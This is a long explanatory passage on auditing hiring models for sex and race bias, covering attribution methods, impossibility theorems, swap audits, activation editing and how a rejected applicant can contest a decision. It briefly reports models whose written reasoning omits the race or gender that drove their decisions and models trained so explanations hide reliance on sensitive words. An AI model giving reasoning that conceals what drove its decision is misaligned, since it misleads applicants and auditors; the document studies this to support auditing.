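None of these checks compares an explanation with a known right answer, but an auditor can create one by training a model on data that follow a planted rule. Katakam trained a small neural network to sort the rows of invented tables into three classes, using tables of 5,000 rows and 20 columns. In one table, the class depended on weighted sums of five columns. In another, it depended on six columns, mostly through products of two columns, so the effect of one column varied with the value of another. The remaining columns were noise.

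Katakam then checked how many of each method's top-ranked columns were also at the top of the true ranking:

| Method | Weighted sums | Products |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| AGOP-IxG (Katakam's own) | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| SHAP | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Random ranking (expected) | 0.25 | 0.30 |

LIME approximates a model with a weighted sum, so it did well when the rule was also a weighted sum. When the rule multiplied inputs together, LIME was barely better than chance. This is worrying for discrimination cases, since the two signs of Anna's sex also interact.

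The true ranking came from the rule, but the methods explain the network, which may have learned something slightly different. The network correctly classified 84% of the test rows in the table with products. Katakam left out the rows the network got wrong, but the network could have classified some of the remaining rows correctly without following the rule.

A removal test on real data found little difference between the same methods. For each method, Katakam took the columns it ranked highest, replaced their values with the column averages, retrained the network and recorded how much accuracy fell. On two datasets, one about income and one about credit card defaults, the five methods' summary scores were within 0.01 of each other. The test uses each method's ranking for a whole dataset, so it could miss differences between explanations of individual cases.

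For CVs, an auditor could train a model with published weights to reject every applicant who mentions chess. The auditor would first change that word in some new CVs to confirm that the model had learned the rule, and then check whether the explanation method found the word. If the model is available only through an interface, the auditor could write the rule into the prompt instead. At least one planted rule should resemble Anna's case, for example by rejecting any CV with either a woman's name or a women's club. Leave-one-out would pass the chess test but give both signs a score of zero if they appeared in the same CV. A method that passes can find that kind of cause in that model. This makes the method more credible elsewhere but doesn't verify any explanation of the employer's model.

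### Equally accurate models, different explanations

An employer often has several equally good models to choose from, and the explanation can depend on which one it picks. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions, using 24 tabular datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP scores was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, and the disagreements were concentrated between types, such as linear models and models built from decision trees, which make predictions using a series of yes-or-no questions. In one example, two models both rated a defendant high-risk, but the main factor according to SHAP was prior convictions for one and age for the other.

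Both those explanations can be faithful, since the two models may use different information to reach the same answer. Thackshanaramana also defines a prediction as a yes or a no, so two models can count as agreeing even if one gives a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. To see why, suppose age and years of experience usually rise together, and of two equally accurate models, one relies more on age and the other more on experience. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a faithful ranking must put age first for one model and experience first for the other. But a stable ranking must be the same for both models, so no ranking can meet all three requirements. Ranking age and experience as tied avoids the contradiction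 but gives up completeness.

For Anna, a faithful explanation matters more than a stable one. She needs to know why the model rejected her, even if another model would have rejected her for a different reason.

### When the employer chooses the method

An engineer repairing a model wants an explanation that reveals the fault, but an employer expecting a legal challenge has an incentive to choose one that hides it. Bordt and colleagues call the engineer's situation cooperative and the employer's adversarial, and argue that after-the-fact explanations of individual decisions are unsuitable for adversarial situations. The party explaining its own decision can choose the method, its settings, the model and the comparison data. Each choice can be defensible, and nobody can show that a different one was correct.

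The explanation for a decision can depend heavily on choices made in producing it. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for the same decision. Fewer than half of those that worked for a model built from decision trees also worked for a simpler model, even when both models agreed about the person. In an invented dataset with two groups, comparing a person with their own group instead of with everyone moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another.

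Anna's employer could do the same by leaving out the comparison with men. If it replaced her name and chess club only with those of other women, both would score zero, and every figure in its report would be true. Developers can also train a model so that some explanations hide its reliance on a sensitive feature.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the supplied explanation and test the decisions directly. Access to the code and training data would not change this, because there would still be several reasonable settings to choose from. Their examples all use tabular data, but the conclusion probably applies more strongly to text, where the employer also decides how to divide the CV and what to substitute for the parts that are removed.

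An explanation can still be useful as a claim that someone can refute, although it doesn't replace a test that the examiner designs. Suppose the employer writes that Anna's experience led to her rejection. If the examiner deletes the experience line and her chance of an interview falls, this suggests that her experience was helping her, contrary to the explanation.

### What Shapley values cannot settle

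Some limits remain even if the employer is honest and computes every score exactly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness (a different property from the completeness of a ranking) requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output for a comparison group. Linearity requires that if the output is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own contribution. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

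A feature's score doesn't show how the model's output would change if the feature changed. Suppose an employer's model uses only years of experience. It gives 0.60 to an applicant with five years, and the average for all applicants is 0.40. Completeness requires the score for experience to equal the difference, +0.20. An applicant who wants to know whether a sixth year would help can't learn that from the score. After five years, the output might rise, stay level, or fall if the model treats the person as overqualified.

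Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for models with many features. They treat the explanation as a diagnostic test for some behaviour near the person's data, such as whether the output changes at all when one feature changes. Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the probability that it correctly reports its absence, both for the worst case among the possible models. If those models are flexible enough, as neural networks normally are, then for any complete and linear method

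sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A coin flip gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the explanation is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near this person, and adjusts their outputs for people further away so that both models get the same score.

Worst cases could be rare in practice, so the researchers also used networks trained on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They tested how well each explanation method could show whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all of these tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on the images.

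They recommend instead running the model on many altered inputs. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitivity of the specified size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A narrower question, such as whether deleting Anna's name and chess club together changes her result, takes far fewer runs.

### When an explanation is informative

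In a version of their paper dated 30 November 2026, Günther and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether an explanation reveals anything about a model beyond what the prediction reveals. Their definition starts with all the models that the recipient considers possible. The prediction rules out models that would have given this person a different output, and the explanation then rules out any remaining models that would have received a different explanation.

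To check whether the second step had any effect, one draws a random sample of other people and lists every combination of outputs that the remaining models could give them. An explanation is informative if there is a nonzero chance that it shortens this list.

Suppose Anna knows that the model's score changes linearly with years of experience. She has three years and a score of 0.40, and the explanation gives the slope at that point as 0.05 per year. She can work out that five years would give her 0.50. Now suppose the line may have ripples too small to affect anyone's score noticeably. The slope at exactly three years could then be anything, so she can't use it to work out her score at five years.

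The same contrast appears for several common methods:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All smooth functions | Functions whose gradient is limited and cannot change too fast |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Counterfactual: some change that reverses the decision | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees up to a fixed depth |
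| Counterfactual: provably the smallest such change | None of the classes they tested | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

An applicant who knows the smallest change that would reverse the decision also knows that no smaller change would. If that change is two more years, for example, one more year would not be enough. Software that produces counterfactuals usually searches for a small change without guaranteeing that it is the smallest, so its results belong in the third row.

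Günther and colleagues also prove that where a single explanation is uninformative, collecting any finite number of explanations for different people is uninformative too. This result concerns what a recipient can rule out with certainty, and they leave open whether many explanations could make some models very unlikely. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful hints for someone debugging a model.

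### From tables to text

Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave text and language models to future research. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that features vary continuously, but note that their proof would also work for features with enough distinct values.

Part of their argument applies to a CV. Shapley values computed by deleting lines depend only on the model's outputs for versions with lines missing. Two models could give the same outputs for all of those versions, and so get identical scores, even if only one of them changes its output when "women's" is replaced with "men's".

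The definition of "informative" is harder to apply to text. In the proofs for tables, a random sample has no chance of containing exactly the altered person from a counterfactual. But there are only finitely many CVs of a given length, so a sample could in principle contain the altered CV. A counterfactual about text would then count as informative even if it gave the outcome for one CV and no information about any other. The formal result therefore fails for text, but that would not help Anna.

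The positive results are hard to use for text because they require the recipient to know that the model is simple. Nobody can give Anna a useful limit on how much a language model's output may change when one word changes. Real models are probably more predictable than the worst cases in the proofs, but an auditor would have to confirm this by running CVs similar to hers through the model.

For small edits, the auditor can be sure of finding the smallest change by deleting each line on its own and then each pair of lines, as in the search for interactions. If no single deletion gets Anna an interview but deleting a pair does, the smallest deletion that works is two lines.

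## Using explanations to detect bias

To find out whether the employer's system disadvantages women in general, an auditor has to examine more CVs than Anna's. A sensible order is to compare the results of women and men, then change the details that indicate sex in individual CVs and rerun the model, and finally use attributions to look for the words responsible for any difference.

### Comparing outcomes by group

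Suppose 100 women and 100 men applied, and the employer interviewed 30 of the women and 50 of the men. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who succeed. The selection-rate ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one:

0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below four fifths (0.8) is a warning sign. With only 200 applicants, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 0.42 to 0.86. The figures are evidence that women do worse, but they aren't enough to establish that the true ratio is below 0.8.

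The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a lender approves 95% of women and 97% of men, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, which is close to equal. But the lender refuses 5% of women and 3% of men, so women are two thirds more likely to be refused.

A low ratio can have a lawful cause, for example if the men who applied had more relevant experience. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to separate lawful causes from unlawful ones. They divide the effect of sex or ethnicity on a CV's score into a part that passes through qualifications (education and years of experience), a part that passes through proxies (name and address), and a remaining direct effect. They calculate each part in both orders and take the average, much as in a Shapley value, because qualifications and proxies can affect each other.

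This requires CVs in which all these features occur together in realistic proportions, so the researchers generated 60,800 from US population statistics. They tested eight models and described five patterns of discrimination that do not show up in overall figures. For example, if women gain four points through their qualifications and lose four through proxies, a comparison of average scores shows no difference between women and men.

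Someone still has to decide what counts as a qualification. Yu and colleagues count education but not address, and accept that other divisions are possible. A career break, for example, would be hard to classify.

### Swapping the signs of sex

Real applicants differ in too many ways for a group comparison to isolate the effect of sex. A counterfactual swap keeps the qualifications the same and changes only the words that signal the group. In Anna's case, the auditor can replace her name with a man's and "women's chess club" with "men's chess club". Suppose the model gives these results:

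| Name | Club | Chance of "invite" |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | women's | 0.40 |
| Daniel | women's | 0.40 |
| Anna | men's | 0.40 |
| Daniel | men's | 0.60 |

An auditor who swapped only the names would conclude that the applicant's sex made no difference. But swapping both signs of the applicant's sex raises the CV's score above the 0.50 threshold, which suggests direct discrimination.

Comparing the two mixed CVs with Daniel's all-male CV shows that restoring either sign of a woman lowers the chance by 0.20, even though the mixed CVs look uninformative next to Anna's original. An auditor should therefore swap every known sign first and then restore them one at a time.

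A name swap can also give different results on different CVs. If Anna had not listed the club, a man's name alone would probably have raised her chance to 0.60. An audit that adds names to otherwise neutral CVs can find a bias that the same swap on a real CV misses.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, ran an experiment much like this on 300 CVs. They varied the header (name, title and pronouns) separately from the wording, which included adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Four models then estimated a salary for each version. The table shows how much the estimate rose when the models played an ordinary recruiter:

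| Model | Male header | Male-coded wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

An audit that varied only the CV's header would have found no disadvantage for women in GPT-4o mini and only about a third of the full disadvantage in Mistral. The effects of the header and the wording mostly add up here, whereas in Anna's case either sign of sex is enough on its own. But the wording is not purely a sign of sex, because one version of a CV might describe a "technical lead" and the other a "people manager", and an employer could reasonably value these differently.

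If the employer's system works in stages, the auditor should swap the name at the first stage. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines systems in which a model summarises each CV before anyone evaluates it. It compares sets of eight summaries that differ only in the applicant's name. Each summary has three factual sentences and a fourth about the applicant's fit for the job. An auditor who changed the name only in the finished summary would miss any effect of the name on the fourth sentence.

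### Can attributions find biased decisions?

Swaps test only the signs the auditor thought of. Attributions score every word, so they could in principle point to decisions and words worth testing. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measured how well this works in hate speech detection, where a model labels online comments as toxic or non-toxic. A biased model might be more likely to call a comment toxic if it mentions Muslims than if it mentions Christians.

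They used two collections of comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and looked at race (Black and white), gender (female and male) and religion (Christian, Muslim and Jewish). They trained BERT and the closely related RoBERTa for the task, and prompted two small generative models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, to answer yes or no.

For every comment, they computed its individual unfairness. This is the change in the probability of the model's chosen label when words for other groups replace the original ones:

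IU = | p(original) − average p(versions about other groups) |.

Wang and colleagues also recorded the attribution score of the words that named the group, taking the score furthest from zero if there were several. They call this score sensitive token reliance. If attributions reveal bias, comments with high reliance should also have high unfairness. To test this, they calculated the correlation between the two separately for each group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values.

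The 14 variants they compared come from nine methods. Besides the attention and gradient methods, these include Kernel SHAP, occlusion (masking part of the text, much like leave-one-out) and DeepLift, which traces the difference from a reference input back through the network. Gradient methods and DeepLift produce a list of numbers for each token, and there are two ways to turn it into one score. Averaging lets positive and negative numbers cancel out, so a list of 3 and −3 becomes 0. Taking the length of the list gives 4.2. These are the correlations for race in Civil Comments:

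| Method | BERT | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Attention flow | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| DeepLift, length | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| DeepLift, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
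| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input, length | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Gradient × input, average | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Occlusion did best on BERT, and the length-based scores did best on Qwen3. Attention did well on BERT but poorly on Qwen3, which is much more like the model that read Anna's CV. The best correlation on Qwen3 was 0.32, so reliance accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness (0.32² ≈ 0.10).

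The scores were more useful for sorting predictions than this suggests. Wang and colleagues split 4,000 Qwen3 predictions into two halves by gradient length. Average unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in the half with longer gradients and 0.09 in the other, so an auditor who examined only the longer-gradient half would have missed very little unfairness.

The model's own judgement was far worse at detecting bias. After each prediction, Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3 whether stereotypes or biases had influenced its answer, and it answered yes for 86 of the 4,000. Those 86 had an average unfairness of 0.065 points, against 2.59 for the rest, so the model mostly flagged predictions that a swap hardly changed. Asking for the five most influential words worked better. When the list included a word for the group, average unfairness was 3.55 points, compared with 1.49 when it didn't.

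A method's faithfulness was a poor guide to how well it found bias. On Qwen3, averaged integrated gradients did better than the length-based version on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but their correlation with unfairness was only 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the length-based version. Wang and colleagues point out that faithfulness tests mask words from the whole text, while unfairness compares one group's words with another's.

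There are two reasons to be careful about applying these results to CVs. First, occlusion, like leave-one-out, would miss redundant signs such as Anna's name and chess club, and CVs probably contain more of these than short comments do. Second, the researchers needed a list of sensitive words to calculate reliance, and an auditor who has such a list can simply run the swaps. Gradients may be a way to screen thousands of decisions with little compute, but the study did not test whether attributions can find a proxy missing from the list, which is where an auditor most needs help.

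### When training suppresses the scores

Developers can also use attributions to make a model less biased. Wang and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa to minimise

task error + α × reliance on sensitive words,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. This reduced several kinds of bias, usually with little loss of accuracy. But the penalty acts directly on the scores, so a low score afterwards may only show that the training worked on the scores.

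To check this, they measured the correlations again on BERT models trained in this way to reduce racial bias. The attention-based scores had become much worse at finding unfair predictions, especially when the penalty used attention. Pruthi and colleagues' work suggests that a model can satisfy such a penalty by moving attention away from the sensitive words while still relying on them. Integrated gradients also became less effective after training with gradient-based penalties. Occlusion and most length-based scores remained effective. Occlusion is probably more robust because it measures a change in the output.

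For similar reasons, an employer should not choose between models by comparing their attributions. Wang and colleagues used attribution methods to rank seven versions of each trained model, and four ways of prompting each generative one, by average reliance on sensitive words. They compared these rankings with individual unfairness on other comments. None of the methods consistently did as well as simply measuring unfairness on a few hundred comments, which ranked the generative set-ups perfectly. The attribution methods were worse than a random ranking at picking out the fairest model.

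Wang and colleagues suspect that debiasing itself changes the attributions. If reliance averages 0.10 in one model and 0.02 in another, the second model may simply produce smaller scores for every word. Comparing decisions within one model avoids this problem.

A swap test alone cannot identify the fairest model either. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of comments with the group words swapped, average unfairness for race fell from 3.17 to 0.50 points. But the model's miss rates for toxic comments about Black people and about white people moved further apart, from a gap of 10.0 points to 18.5. Because a model can pass nearly every swap and still make more mistakes about one group, an auditor needs to compare error rates between groups as well as run swap tests.

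### Audits of hiring decisions

Several teams have used swaps to audit language models in hiring. Jiafu An and colleagues generated about 361,000 fictitious CVs with random qualifications and had five models score them from 0 to 100. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.379 points higher than white men, white women 0.223 higher and Black men 0.303 lower. All five models favoured women, and most marked down Black men.

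An audit of ethnicity alone would have missed most of this. If all four groups are the same size, Black applicants average only 0.07 points less than white applicants, because the advantage for Black women nearly cancels out the penalty for Black men. The selection-rate ratio would not have indicated a problem either. With a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, Black men's chance of advancing fell by 1.4 percentage points, which gives a ratio of roughly 0.96. Across a large labour market, that difference still affects many people.

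Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models for a yes or no on pairs of applicants to real job postings, with only the name different. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, only the applicant with a typically white name advanced in 953 of 24,024 pairs, and only the one with a typically Black name in 443. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

Pairs in which both applicants received the same decision don't show the direction of any bias. To test whether chance could explain the imbalance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's statistic, (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), where b and c are the two counts. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, and these counts give about 186.

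GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names, and none of the 12 with results for gender significantly favoured men. Many leaned towards Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, or women, by up to 5.80. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues think the reversal came from changes in how developers train models after the initial training, but the evidence for the earlier pattern comes from a single model.

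Audits of systems that search for matching CVs found a different pattern. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, report significant discrimination by some systems, especially against Black men. According to the University of Washington, the three models in their study favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over white men's. These percentages measure how often a preference appeared, not how large it was.

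Such biases may remain even when a recruiter makes the final choice. In another University of Washington study, 528 people chose between candidates with and without recommendations from a simulated AI system. They showed little bias on their own but copied the system's bias when it gave recommendations.

### Why the audits disagree

An's team and Gao's team both tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it favoured women in one study and men in the other. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes a similar conflict between two audits of CV screening by the same version of ChatGPT. One audit found extensive gender and racial bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

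The audits reach different results partly because they measure different outputs. An's team asked for scores on CVs with random qualifications. Gao's team asked for yes-or-no decisions and set the temperature to zero, which hides effects on applicants far from the borderline. Keita and colleagues asked for salaries in their main experiment, using 2,484 CVs in 12 versions each. All five models gave men higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. A system could therefore invite more women to interview and still suggest lower pay for them.

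A model's bias can also depend on the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs from IT workers, with names that signalled race and gender, and told the models not to discriminate. In a simple prompt, this instruction kept the gaps between groups close to zero. When they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2% to 11%, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6% to 9%. Across their experiments, the gaps reached 12% and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

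Removing the diversity statements from the company's description, a suspected source of the bias, made little difference. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the bias in the three commercial systems, but the bias returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. *Small Changes, Big Impact*, a Singapore study by Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), found that asking for a short rationale before the decision increased bias in some models. An employer that starts asking a model for reasons, so that it can explain its decisions, may therefore also change those decisions.

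Published results are therefore a poor substitute for testing the system that rejected Anna, using the employer's instructions, threshold and kind of output. Models also change quickly, and the newest one in Gao and colleagues' study dates from April 2026.

### Removing the information inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by editing the numbers inside models with published weights. At each layer, they averaged these numbers over texts about women and over texts about men. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction that tracks the person's sex. They found a direction for race in the same way. The edit moves every text to the midpoint along that direction:

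v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

Here v is the list of numbers at one position in the text, u is the direction (scaled to length 1) and b is the midpoint. Suppose texts about women average 3 along this direction and texts about men average 1, so b is 2. Anna's CV might be at 3.4 and Daniel's at 0.8. After the edit, both are at 2 and differ only in other respects.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1% in most tests and under 2.5% in all of them, even though the directions came from a separate set of invented texts. Most models lost little general ability. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Mistral Small's score fell by 0.1 percentage points and Gemma 3 12B's fell by 3.7.

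The edit changed the decisions, so it is also better evidence of what caused the bias than an attention map would be. However, an employer that rents its model through an interface can't make this edit. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision after a swap, and the reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

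### Proxies in anonymised CVs

Language models can infer a candidate's ethnicity and gender from a CV even when the name is removed. Tan and colleagues wrote 100 CVs without names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two genders to make 4,000 versions. The models they tested could identify ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997, and gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980. Although the qualifications were identical, the 18 models in the study tended to favour CVs whose details were associated with Chinese and white men.

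Tan and colleagues then removed the details step by step to see which ones revealed the applicants' ethnicity and gender. Gemini 3 Flash inferred ethnicity almost entirely from languages. Without them, its score fell from 0.972 to 0.130, close to the 0.10 that a model would get by naming the same group every time. Hobbies and activities revealed gender. The details were deliberately stereotypical, such as baking for women and martial arts for men, so ethnicity and gender are probably harder to infer from real CVs.

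Writing style can also be a clue to an applicant's gender. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that employers may infer gender from other signals when the name is missing. An auditor can replace a hobby on a resume, but changing the writing style without changing the content is much harder.

*Rule of Thumb* (2026) offers a way to look for proxies without listing them first. In one test, GPT-4.1 nano picked out IT workers from summaries of invented CVs. The method then explained the model's choices using the words of the summaries and each candidate's race, gender and political orientation, which the model had not received. If gender is important in such an explanation, words correlated with gender probably affected the decisions. Those words could include genuine qualifications, so the auditor would still have to find and test them.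 The auditor would also need to know the applicants' gender, which many employers don't record.

### What else a name signals

Keita and colleagues note that a name also conveys education, income and citizenship. A model that marks down a name common in an ethnic minority might be responding to the social class the name suggests. Their versions contain 670 to 1,452 different full names per group, which keeps a few unusual names from determining the result but would not remove any difference in perceived class between whole groups.

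An auditor can ask people to rate how well-off each name sounds, then compare names with similar ratings. Suppose minority names score 0.42 on average and other names 0.50, but the gap shrinks to 0.02 among names with the same rating. Most of the gap would then be associated with perceived class. That would weaken a claim of direct ethnic discrimination, but a claim of indirect discrimination could remain because minority applicants would still do worse.

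Karvonen and Marks had the same difficulty with colleges, which also differ in prestige. They added membership of an alumni network to CVs and found that models favoured graduates of historically Black colleges, such as Howard, over those of Georgetown and Emory. Removing the race direction reduced the gap, which suggests that the models were using race. However, the race direction came partly from names and may also contain information about class, which makes this evidence less conclusive.

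In Anna's case, the auditor should try several women's names and several men's names. If her chance varies as much among the women's names as it does between the women's and men's names, the result is weak evidence about the effect of sex.

### Legitimate uses of a sensitive word

A sensitive word can have a high impact score even when the model is not biased. A nurse applying to a women's health clinic may write that she has worked in women's health for ten years, and a good model should give her credit for it. Swapping "women's health" for "men's health" would remove a relevant qualification, so a lower rating would be justified. The auditor should keep that phrase and change only the signs of the nurse's own sex.

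The researchers had to allow for this too. Wang and colleagues excluded comments that insulted a group, because a slur is a good reason to call a comment toxic. Tan and colleagues left out jobs that required a particular language, because speaking Tamil would be a real advantage in some of them.

The size of a word's score does not show whether a model was right to rely on that word. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) used SHAP to score how much each word influenced two models that flag biased sentences in the news. "Antisemitic" was among the most influential words for both, though a neutral report of an antisemitic attack would also contain it. For one model, the average word score was higher in sentences it flagged wrongly than in those it flagged correctly.

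### Explanations that work better for some groups

A bias audit that relies on attributions may be less reliable for one group than for another. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) applied six attribution methods to four BERT-type models and GPT-2, mostly using pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words. They measured how faithful the explanations were, how concentrated they were on a few words, and how much they changed when the input was slightly altered. Every method could produce significant differences between male and female sentences. The differences remained when the models had learned only from unbiased data, so the researchers mainly blame the explanation methods.

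With more than 1,600 pairs in each of the main datasets, even a small difference can be statistically significant. In some of the tasks, the model had to identify the gender in the sentence, whereas a hiring model should ignore it. The results therefore don't show how large the problem would be for CVs, but they are a good reason to check hiring models for it.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that attribution methods can also favour certain words or positions. Names usually come at the top of a CV and clubs near the bottom, so a method that favours the end of a text could exaggerate the club's role. Reordering the lines would show whether the scores depend on the words or their position.

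An auditor can compare the methods' reliability for women and men by planting one rule that penalises women's CVs and another that penalises men's. If the attributions identify the responsible words in 90% of the men's CVs but only 60% of the women's, an attribution that shows no sign of bias is much weaker evidence of fair treatment for a woman like Anna than for a man.

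## Using an explanation to contest a decision

To challenge her rejection, Anna needs evidence about what the model did when it processed her CV. Most of that evidence is on other people's computers, and the employer or the provider may soon delete it, so she should ask for it early, even before she knows exactly what is wrong with the decision.

### What to ask for

Anna's first step is to write to the employer. Under the GDPR, the employer normally has one month to answer, plus up to two more if the request is complex. Besides an explanation, she should ask for everything an independent tester would need to rerun the decision.

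| What to ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact text the model received | It may contain missing, misread or outdated facts |
| The employer's instructions and threshold | A tester cannot reproduce the decision without them |
| The model's name, version and settings | A rerun may otherwise test a different system |
| Every score and answer, and any written reasoning | The employer may have run the model more than once, or sent a letter that doesn't match the output |
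| Records of human review, including how often reviewers overrule the model | They help to establish whether the decision was solely automated |
| Results for all applicants, by sex | A claim of indirect discrimination depends on them |

The employer may refuse some of this, since even CK got no general right to other people's scores. Górski reads a 2023 Amsterdam Court of Appeal judgment, in a case brought by Uber drivers, as requiring disclosure of only the weights that apply across all cases. Those weights would hardly help a driver show that the system had misjudged him. The CJEU's later phrase, "actually applied", gives Anna a better basis for asking about her own CV.

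Employers commonly delete rejected applicants' files after some months, because the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. If Anna needs her data for a legal claim, Article 18 lets her ask the employer to keep it but not use it for anything else. She should also save the file she uploaded, the job advertisement and every message with its timestamp.

A time stamp alone can be evidence that a decision was automated. Derek Mobley applied for a job at 12:55 a.m. through software made by Workday and was rejected less than an hour later. The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that rejections in the middle of the night made it plausible that the decisions were automated.

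If the employer will not reconsider, Anna can complain to the data protection authority. This costs nothing, and the authority can demand information that she cannot. But it normally can't award compensation, so she needs a court or an employment tribunal for that. Her country's equality body may help with a discrimination claim. She should not wait for one procedure to end before she starts another, since the time limit for a discrimination claim can be as short as a few months, and the Austrian credit complaint took almost six and a half years. In the United States, she would have to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, within 180 days, or 300 in states with their own agency.

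### When the provider holds the evidence

The employer normally owes the explanation under the GDPR, and a provider that processes CVs for it must help answer requests like Anna's. But the employer can only pass on what it or the provider has kept. The employer may have saved the prompt and the answer, while only the provider knows whether it later changed the model.

In Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, his lawyers asked for data on people who had applied to Workday's customers. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that a judge refused the request on 29 May 2026 because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Workday's contract gives customers ownership of their content (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Yet some employers that had received subpoenas said the lawyers should get the data from Workday. The judge encouraged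 the parties to resolve this themselves.

The judge also let Workday withhold its own bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the tests. The judge found that Workday did not waive the privilege by publicly mentioning that it tests for bias.

An applicant who suspects that an employer used an outside tool should therefore write at once to both the employer and the tool's supplier and ask each which records it holds. An employer can avoid much of the problem by keeping its own copy of every prompt and answer.

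### Contesting assumes that the decision is wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking algorithmic recourse. People who seek recourse accept that the decision was right and ask what they could change, while people who contest it believe it was wrong and look for evidence to overturn it. If the employer tells Anna that two more years of experience would get her an interview, she can go and get that experience, but the advice gives her no argument that she should have had an interview this time.

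Freiesleben and colleagues hold decision-makers to their own aims. Suppose the employer wants to interview people who would do the job well. Nobody can observe that in advance, so the employer accepts some risk and interviews anyone with at least a 50% chance of doing well. Its decision about Anna can then be wrong in two senses:

- It is normatively incorrect if she would in fact have done the job well.
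- It is epistemically incorrect if people with her record really have a chance of 50% or more, and the employer rejected her because its model or its data were wrong.

The true probability for someone with features x is p(x), and the model's estimate from the data on file is p̂(x̃). The decision is epistemically incorrect when the two are on opposite sides of the threshold.

Legal scholars have suggested that an explanation can reveal an error in a decision when the explanation conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for three popular kinds of explanation, such a conflict shows at most that the model makes an error on some case close to the person's, which may not be the person's own, even if common sense is right.

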